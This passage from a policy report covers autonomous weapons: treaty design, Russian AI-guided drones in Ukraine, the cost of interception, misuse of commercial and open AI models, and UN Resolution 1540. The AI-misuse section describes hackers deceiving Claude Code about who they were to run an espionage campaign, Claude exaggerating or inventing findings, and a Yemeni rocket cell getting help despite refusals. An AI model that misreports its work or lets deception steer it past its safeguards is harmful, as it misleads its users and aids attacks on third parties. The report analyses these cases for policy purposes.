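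A treaty's terms also affect how safe it is to join. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a member facing an outsider scored 0 because it had no good defence. If interceptors, jammers and hardened radios raised that score to 1, staying out would no longer be better than joining. Members could buy that protection under a treaty that bans weapons which hunt people but clearly permits automatic systems which shoot down drones and missiles. If a treaty banned all autonomous weapons, its members would lose this protection, and exposed states would be right to refuse to join.

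Some governments worry that a separate treaty would divert effort from the CCW and give the major powers an excuse to abandon it. The history of landmines offers some reassurance. The CCW tightened its protocol on mines in 1996, but critics thought the result so weak that they wrote the Ottawa Convention the following year. Both agreements survived, and China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all accepted the weaker protocol. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could likewise draft a strong treaty outside the CCW while the expert group works towards its 2028 deadline, and also accept whatever modest protocol the major powers will agree to. Only the weaker text would legally bind the armies that defenders have most reason to fear.

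## Russia's AI-guided drones and Ukraine's defences

In the months before Russia resisted binding rules in Geneva, its forces in Ukraine were testing drones that select their own targets. One of them crashed in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. It reportedly ran on a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine stops most of the larger drones that Russia launches, but jamming, one of its cheapest defences, has no effect on a drone that flies without a radio link or satellite signal.

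### How jamming led to autonomy

Most small attack drones carry a camera and a radio, and a pilot steers them by watching the video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the pilot loses the picture or the controls. Other jammers drown out the satellite signals that a drone uses to work out its position. Software can replace these signals at three points in a flight:

- Navigation by stored images: the drone's computer compares the ground below with pictures that its operators loaded before take-off, and corrects the course. A person still sets the destination.
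- Terminal guidance: the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps steering towards it if the signal fails.
- Target selection: the software searches the camera image for kinds of object it has learned to recognise, and steers into one of them without anyone's approval.

Only target selection makes a drone an autonomous weapon.

The value of each function depends on where the enemy puts its jammers. Suppose the radio link has a 60% chance of lasting until the pilot can see a target, and then a 50% chance of lasting through the final approach. A piloted drone needs the link for both stages, so it arrives 30% of the time. A drone with perfect terminal guidance needs the link only for the first stage, so it arrives 60% of the time. If the chance of the link lasting through the first stage is only 20%, terminal guidance cannot raise the success rate above 20%.

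The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so Ukrainian drones lost contact soon after launch. A drone that needs no link avoids this problem, but it must find its way and then recognise a target. If each step works 80% of the time, 64% of these drones succeed, however strong the jamming is. Better jamming therefore gives an enemy more reason to build autonomous weapons.

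Both armies first tried the simpler solution of drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, but it adds weight and limits range. These drones were popular in 2024 and early 2025 partly because image recognition often worked poorly. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

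### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the drone in June 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, Russia first used it in combat in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

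Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese circuit board. The drone also carried a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive for storing images, and a downward-facing laser sensor that may help it follow the shape of the ground. A mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card let a pilot take control.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that V2Us which came down in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication. Nobody could have steered the later drones, but this does not prove that they selected targets, since a drone can also fly to a fixed point on a map and explode there. CSIS bases its claim that they did select targets on the onboard software,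 reportedly a version of YOLOv5, a free program that finds objects in images.

The best-known V2U attack was in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Seven drones circled, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a nearby market. Beskrestnov concluded that the drones had selected the crowd autonomously and that coloured markings on their wings helped them keep formation. CSIS treats the attack as evidence that a group of drones selected its targets autonomously. Long War Journal is more cautious. It adds that if the account is right, either the software could not distinguish civilian targets from military ones or its makers had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles.

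The timing also casts doubt on whether the attack was autonomous. V2Us that came down weeks later still had modems, so a pilot may have chosen the market. The drones from autumn that had no modems are better evidence of autonomy, although none of their attacks is as well known.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. On 6 July 2026, about six flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near people sheltering close to the station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

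The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from them. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The Russians had not encrypted the data, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object to attack, including propane tanks.

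People still made most of the decisions. They chose the petrol station, loaded the images of the route, trained the software and launched the drone. The software was meant to pick the exact object to hit once the drone was close. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get around an apartment building and hit the wall before the software could pick one.

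Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The description is fair, but the immediate cause of death seems to have been a flying error rather than a mistaken choice of target. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the wall, though an older type of drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have hit it.

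The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Journalists saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The claims about the radio silence and the contents of the code come only from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia and wants tighter sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that the readable computers came both from this attack and from test drones that had failed to explode.

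A drone with a Jetson computer and no antenna could still be heading for a point that a person chose, because navigation by stored images also needs a capable computer. DroneXL therefore goes too far in arguing that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. The drone's code would show whether it selects its own targets, so Ukraine could strengthen its case considerably by letting an independent laboratory examine the code.

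Ukrainian officials say the tests over Zaporizhzhia began in May and concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. They do not know why Russia chose these targets. It may have chosen pumps and tanks because they stay in place and look similar from one station to the next, which makes them easy to recognise. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on its petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, but there is no sign that all the drones were autonomous. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can correct them.

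The strike also exposes a gap in the September 2026 definition, which depends on who selects the target. If the target was the propane tank, the software selected it and the Molniya meets the definition. A Russian lawyer could answer that the target was the petrol station, which a person chose, and that the software only refined the aim. This argument weakens as the area the person chooses grows, because the software makes more of the decision. Someone who chooses a whole district instead of one petrol station has left most of the decision to the software.

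### How the 2025 judgement has aged

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. Within months, that assessment no longer held for terminal guidance. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone now has it as standard. The software is simple and follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognising it as a tank or a lorry.

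Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. A basic Molniya originally cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. A Lancet costs an estimated $50,000 or so. The Russian army evidently preferred thousands of cheap drones with crude guidance to fewer expensive ones with more sophisticated guidance.

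The 2025 judgement has proved more accurate for target selection, which both sides were still testing in the summer of 2026. Russian claims in this area also need checking. The drone maker Kronshtadt began advertising swarms of cooperating drones in 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had ever fielded them. When the makers of the Lancet credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied one of the videos thought a person had probably steered the final approach.

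However, Russia may take the step from terminal guidance to target selection more quickly than the earlier ones, because the tests in Zaporizhzhia used a drone it already builds in large numbers. Once the software works well enough, Russia will mainly need to fit that drone with a better computer.

### A civilian computer in four weapons

The Jetson Orin is a computing module for robots, cameras and other machines that need to interpret images on the spot. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists four types of Russian weapon in which Ukrainian investigators have found the module: the V2U, the Molniya, a version of the Shahed, and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile.

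The Shahed is a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds under the name Geran. The version with a Jetson, which investigators found in June 2025, also had a camera, and its computer compared objects in the picture with stored models, either to home in on a target or to select one. The evidence that the missile uses AI is much weaker. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

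Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia, but accepts that they are widely available from resellers and that it cannot trace each one. The module in the missile dates from March 2025, three years after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions, so Russia was not just using up old stock. American officials have named China and Hong Kong as the main transit points for restricted technology, and Ukraine estimates that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

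CSIS examined 705 parts that could support AI, all taken from Russian drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory units, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the parts. These shares are based on where the manufacturers have their headquarters, so they are consistent with China's role as the main supply route, since an American chip can reach Russia through a Chinese dealer. The sample includes any processor that could in theory run AI software, so it does not show that investigators found hundreds of autonomous drones.

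Cutting off supply works poorly against a part like this because the buyer needs so little of it. If a module costs $400 and the rest of a Molniya $300, smugglers who tripled the module's price would raise the drone's cost from $700 to $1,500, which is still 3% of the price of a Lancet. At the September 2025 rate of launches, fitting every Molniya-2 would take about 26,000 modules a year. A few dealers could buy that many in small orders that look like a robotics firm's. Governments have a better chance of controlling data-centre chips, which are far more expensive and needed by the thousand in one place.

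Stricter rules would also hurt the schools, farms and factories that use such computers, and possibly Ukraine's own drone makers, who rely heavily on commercial technology. Nvidia could require each module to contact the company before it starts working, but a reseller could activate it before sending it on. Free programs such as YOLOv5 are even harder to withhold.

Sanctions can still be worthwhile, even if their results are modest. Ukraine publishes the markings on the parts it recovers, which helps investigators find the dealers who sold them. Closing one dealer forces Russia to find another, and may leave a factory short of parts for some weeks. A shortage could also push designers towards slower processors, which would make target recognition less reliable. None of this would stop a determined state for long, so defenders have to assume drone attacks will continue.

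### What Ukraine shoots down

The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds in October 2026 and that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, or 75%. It credits aircraft, missile units, mobile groups with guns, drone operators and electronic warfare. Ukraine destroyed 89% of the ordinary propeller-driven Shaheds but 66% of the newer jet-powered ones.

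Those rates imply that about 61% of the Shaheds were jets, and that jets made up about five in six of those that got through. If all 6,473 had been the propeller type and Ukraine had still stopped 89%, about 710 would have got through instead of 1,614.

Ukraine did better in late November. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22–28 November, including 1,126 jet-powered ones, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others escaped interception. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, gives overall interception rates for the previous winter and spring.

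| Period | Jet-powered Shaheds stopped | Other drones stopped | All drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | not given | not given | 80% |
| March 2026 | not given | not given | 90% |
| October 2026 | 66% | 89% | 75% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 77% | 91% | 83% |

All these figures come from Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in good results. The groups also differ slightly, because the October figures cover only Shaheds, while the "other drones" in November include cheap decoys. Results also vary from raid to raid. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported a record on 30 September, but the October average was 66%.

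Speed seems to explain the decline since March better than AI does. An ordinary Shahed cruises at about 185 kilometres an hour, and the fastest jet version can reach about 600. If a sensor detects a drone 20 kilometres away, the crew has more than six minutes to stop an ordinary Shahed but only two to stop the fastest jet version. Many interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it, fly at around 300 kilometres an hour, too slow to catch a jet from behind.

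Russia will probably keep up the pressure. UNN's *Україна перехоплює до 99% російських ударних дронів, але ворог готує нову загрозу* (2026) reports that Russia plans to make up to 3,000 jet drones a month. The October figures imply that Russia launched about 3,900 that month, more than the planned output, so the plan may cover only some models, or Russia may have been using up stocks.

AI could still weaken these defences. Electronic warfare, one of the layers Ukraine relies on, would be less effective against Shaheds that navigate by stored images. Drones that fly without radio contact with a pilot are also harder to detect, because there are no pilot signals for radio receivers to pick up. Radar can still detect them, but Russia has begun to fit some Shaheds with a seeker that homes in on radar transmissions. Ukraine also has thousands of microphones on poles to pick up engine noise. They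 emit no signal for such a seeker to follow, and an American general said in 2024 that they cost about $400 to $500 each.

Defenders can also use the recovered software to learn what the drones are trained to find. If that includes propane tanks, owners can cover the tanks, move them or put out decoys. This would probably work only until the Russians retrained the software, and they may start encrypting it now that Ukraine has read it.

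### The cost of an interception

Most public estimates put the cost of an ordinary Shahed between $20,000 and $50,000. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost roughly $1,000 to $5,000 each, and an advanced missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. The average cost of an interception is uncertain because Ukraine's totals do not separate interceptions by guns, missiles and interceptor drones.

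If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and succeeds one time in three, each success costs $9,000 on average, about a quarter of the price of a $35,000 Shahed. Two Patriot missiles fired at the same Shahed would cost more than 200 times as much as the drone. Ukraine therefore has good reason to save its Patriots for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop. Machine guns cost even less per shot, but their crews have to be close to the drone's path.

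The comparison looks much worse for Ukraine when the target is a Molniya. If a Molniya with a Jetson costs about $1,000, the same $9,000 interception costs nine times as much as the drone. Stopping 2,200 of them a month this way would cost Ukraine about $20 million, while the drones would cost Russia about $2.2 million.

Shooting down even a cheap drone is worthwhile if the interception costs less than the damage it prevents. A Molniya that hits a full propane tank can do far more than $9,000 of damage, as well as kill people. But an attacker can use cheap drones to exhaust the defender's stock of interceptors, then send expensive ones. Nets, walls and covers around likely targets are therefore valuable even if they stop only some drones, because they keep working without using up interceptors.

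### Strikes on factories and Ukraine's own autonomous weapons

Ukraine also attacks Russian weapons factories. In July 2025 its drones hit the Kupol plant, where Russia assembles Shaheds, in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. In November 2026 Militarnyi reported that a workshop damaged by Ukrainian Flamingo missiles at the Votkinsk missile plant had been completely demolished. Such attacks make most sense where production needs specialised machinery, as it does for jet engines. The Molniya was first built in garages, and people can cut its foam and plywood almost anywhere, so bombing one workshop would probably not reduce supply for long.

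Ukraine is matching Russia with AI-guided drones of its own. Some of its long-range drones reportedly navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. In May 2025 a Ukrainian company tested a larger drone, the GOGOL-M, that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a minister, said that a mothership drone of this kind could find and strike targets autonomously. In 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, told The New York Times that the Ukrainian military was testing systems that select targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from those tests. Such weapons may help Ukraine on the battlefield, but they are unlikely to deter Russia from using its own, because both armies are already testing them.

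Ukraine also supports international rules and endorsed the A Coruña declaration. The tests do not strictly conflict with the declaration, which does not forbid weapons from selecting their own targets. A binding ban would be harder for Ukraine to accept, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and gains a great deal from drones that need no pilot.

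## Hackers and armed groups using commercial and open AI models

Russia built its autonomous drones around a computer that anyone can buy. Hackers and armed groups can also get capable AI easily, by renting a commercial model or downloading an open one. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies caught state spies, criminals, a lone activist and a rocket-building cell in Yemen using their models.

### The campaign of September 2025

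In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by hackers it links to the Chinese state, who misused Claude Code, a tool built on its AI model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

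Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a flaw and which data to take. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The hackers deceived the model about who they were, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected their sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this only because the hackers were using its servers. No supplier would have been monitoring them if they had run a model on their own computers.

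Outside specialists were sceptical. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that others could have used to check its account or search their own networks. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

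The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and could see only what happened on Claude. Such a measure gives heavy weight to thousands of routine scans and leaves out the hours a person spent planning elsewhere. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its results.

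### What the cases of 2026 add

Later cases have made the basic claim easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it published technical traces for several of them. The hacking cases include:

- Russian spies: a group whose work matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. When security products detected its tools, AI agents rebuilt them.
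- Criminals: suspected affiliates of a collective called ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- Students in China: a group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month.
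- A lone activist: a French speaker tracked 42 targets linked to European politics and got into at least 14. The activist then published a service for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

In May 2026 Google also reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to build a program that exploits a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals planned to use it widely, but their own errors probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the software's maker fixed the flaw. In September Google reported that an attacker's AI agents had compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

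People still chose the targets in most of these operations. In November 2026, Google described an intrusion that its analysts believe was the first run by AI from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The system monitored security fixes for widely used software and attacked sites that had not yet installed them. It also left many traces, which gives defenders a better chance of detecting it.

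Anthropic notes that none of the hacking cases it reported depended on an entirely new technique. Intruders still got in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but one person can now do work that used to take a team. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a state, which makes retaliation harder. Google used comments in the code to trace its November case to Russian speakers, but did not name a group or a government.

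The companies choose which cases to publish, mainly see what happens on their own systems, and also sell security tools. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what attackers can do, but they do not show how common such attacks are.

### Four ways to get a model without building one

Misusing an account is the simplest route to a commercial model. An outsider can register under a false name, buy access from a reseller or steal an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a paid account. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month, so the activist's traffic blended in with that of the real customers. Bans often slow such users only briefly. After Anthropic shut out a platform that sold access in countries Anthropic does not serve, the operator was back within days.

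Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI agents, and no longer for their technical skill.

Hackers and armed groups can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Developers cannot see what people do with the downloaded models, ban users or take the models back. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allow it to help develop attack programs.

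In another test, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, gave the open Chinese model Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated company network and had it attack unaided. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would be harder to attack. But at a 10% success rate, someone who attacked 22 networks as weak as this one would have a 90% chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.9²²).

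A company can also copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic attributes unauthorised distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese AI companies, and counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. The original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. An armed group could hardly run such a campaign itself, but it benefits if a company releases the copy openly. Anthropic competes with these companies and can see only part of their training, so its counts are better evidence of how much they collected than of how much their models improved.

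Finally, an outsider could steal the model's files and get the original with all its capabilities. RAND, an American think tank, listed 38 ways of doing this in 2024. A smaller leak happened in 2023, when the files of Meta's LLaMA spread online after the company had shared them only with approved researchers. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen advanced hacking groups attack frontier models directly. Later that year a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal never got it, but did get other companies' API keys. Running a large stolen model also requires expensive servers, which a state could easily provide but an armed group might not.

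### The lag, and why it gives defenders time

Closed models are still ahead of open ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking tasks, six or seven months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

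The lag in general ability is shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months on average. The real lag may be longer, because developers can train on questions from public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones.

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can decide who uses it and watch for misuse. Nobody can do this once an open model has the same ability. Defenders have until then to use the closed model to find software flaws and to fix them. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's developers and users together fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open model catches up after six months, about 260 flaws are left for attackers to find with it.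 If it catches up after four months, about 410 are left.

AISI warned that a shorter lag between closed and open models gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as calling the risk from open models "persistent and irreversible". In April 2026, AISI's tests of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. With a lag of six or seven months, open models would reach that level in October or November 2026, so defenders probably have little time left to prepare.

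The lag between closed and open models protects defenders only from people who cannot access the closed ones. A hacker with a stolen access key does not have to wait six months for an open model to catch up, unless the closed model's safeguards block the misuse.

### Restricted release, early access and patching

Developers have started to use the lag deliberately. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. It later released a model called Fable to the public, with extra safeguards against hacking.

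Some evidence suggests that restriction works. Up to August 2026 Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Mythos or Fable, and all the hacking cases in its September report involved weaker models. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. Restriction by one company therefore achieves much less if a competitor with an equally strong model does not do the same. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, however, and may have missed some misuse.

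Early access has uncovered many software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% were still unpatched at the time. A backlog was expected at first, but it shows that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that does not break anything else and get users to install it.

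Patching can prevent attacks, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google told the software's maker about the flaw that criminals planned to exploit in May 2026, and believes its discovery may have prevented the attack, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Two fixes for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, came out on 21 October 2026. Within days, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared, though most did not work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

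Installing fixes quickly therefore matters far more than it used to. If half of the users who still lack a fix install it each week, about 5% of users will still be exposed to an attack that takes a month to build, and 74% to one that takes three days. Software makers can help by installing updates automatically and by shipping security fixes as soon as they publish them.

Installing patches quickly does not protect against flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such flaws exploited by attackers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may not be the only reason for the increase, since investigators may also have become better at noticing attacks. Defenders need early access to strong models so that they can find these flaws first, and networks that limit what an intruder can reach.

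Critics object that restricting models slows defenders too. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals cannot.

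Both have a point, but they are describing different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can use a strong model during an emergency, when an application process that takes weeks would be useless to them. A hospital has few such people and depends on its suppliers to find and fix flaws, so restricted release suits it well if those suppliers are on the list. Restricted release suits Hugging Face only if developers approve most serious security teams in advance, including small teams and those abroad. A list limited to a few dozen large American companies would leave many defenders waiting for the same open models as the attackers.

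### What the Libya report left open

The most famous claim about AI and irregular fighters comes from the UN panel's March 2021 account of the 2020 fighting in Libya. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating fighters. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons involved.

That sentence also covered larger, remotely piloted drones, so it does not attribute any casualty to the Kargu-2. The panel described what the manufacturers had programmed the weapon to do, but did not show that anyone had used it in autonomous mode in this battle. STM, its manufacturer, later said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target without an operator's command.

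The panel found that Türkiye had supplied the weapon in breach of an arms embargo, and the forces using it fought for the government that the UN recognised. The case therefore also does not show an armed group acquiring the weapon by its own efforts. It is stronger evidence that a state can supply its allies on the ground with advanced weapons despite a binding ban.

### Drones in Africa and the Middle East

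Many armed groups still fly their drones by ordinary remote control. The Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, does much the same in Mali and Burkina Faso, and Islamic State West Africa Province has attacked army bases in north-eastern Nigeria with armed drones. Separatists in northern Mali have used drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, a method they could have copied from Ukraine. In each case a pilot watches the video and picks the target.

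Longer-range drones usually fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch. One launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan for several days, and the Sudanese army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting. Investigators have not shown that software selected the target in any of these attacks. Such drones are dangerous because of their range and payload, which armed groups get mostly by importing parts or whole weapons.

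The groups have had little reason to want more autonomy so far. Jamming pushed Russia and Ukraine towards AI guidance, but armies in the Sahel have far fewer jammers, so the groups' drone pilots usually keep their radio link. The groups will probably want more autonomy as those armies buy jammers. The armies would be wise to spend part of the money on nets, guns and interceptors, which also work against drones that have no radio link.

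AI programming tools may make the change easier. Anthropic found that a cell in northern Yemen, where the Houthis control most of the territory, used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers. The cell was working on a rocket with a phone-type computer and homing guidance for the final part of its flight, and on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude refused many of the cell's requests but not all of them. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

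Such a project may need only a few people. In a second case, starting in May 2026, a small team of Russian freelancers, probably not part of the state, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team ran it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report any flights.

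Both groups already had hardware and technical knowledge, and neither is known to have fielded a working weapon. A militia without engineers would get less from the same model. But Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell after the cell had already received most of what it needed to continue on its own. If the cell had used an open model, the company could not have banned it at all.

### Resolution 1540

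Armed groups cannot join treaties, so UN Security Council Resolution 1540 instead requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the world learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology through a private network.

The resolution places three main duties on every UN member:

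- It must not support non-state groups that try to obtain these weapons or the means of delivering them.
- It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire, transport or use them.
- It must keep account of related materials, guard them, and control its borders and exports.

A Council committee collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but cannot punish anyone. Nearly every UN member has sent the committee at least one report.

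The resolution's great advantage is that it applies even to states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan must all keep nuclear weapons away from armed groups, and Pakistan voted for the rule while it sat on the Security Council. Governments that refuse limits on their own arsenals may still accept a duty to keep the same weapons from rebels and terrorists.

Resolution 1540 does not cover most weaponised AI. It applies to drones only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it does not cover an autonomous drone with ordinary explosives. Resolution 2370 of 2017 calls on states to cut off terrorists' supply of weapons, including drones and their components. It does not mention AI models, and governments disagree about which groups are terrorists.

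The Council could adopt a similar resolution for autonomous weapons. It could require states to criminalise supplying them to armed groups, control exports of military guidance software and ensure that AI companies protect the files of their strongest models. China, Russia and the United States could each veto the resolution, but they might well choose not to, since all three fear attacks by armed groups and none would have to give up a weapon. They would be much less likely to accept a ban on releasing open models, because American and Chinese companies publish them.

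Some governments objected in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for the whole world, and they would probably object again. In practice, the duty also works only where a government can and will carry it out. Mali cannot control exports across borders it does not hold. The Council has banned arms supplies to the Houthis since 2015, but UN experts have repeatedly found Iranian weapons in the group's possession.

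A new resolution would work best on things that groups cannot easily make or download, such as jet engines, military warheads and finished autonomous weapons. States already license the export of many of these, and smugglers have to move them physically, so they can be intercepted. The resolution would do little about free object-recognition software or an open model that thousands of people have already saved on their own computers.

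## A draft treaty against superintelligence and its rules for non-parties

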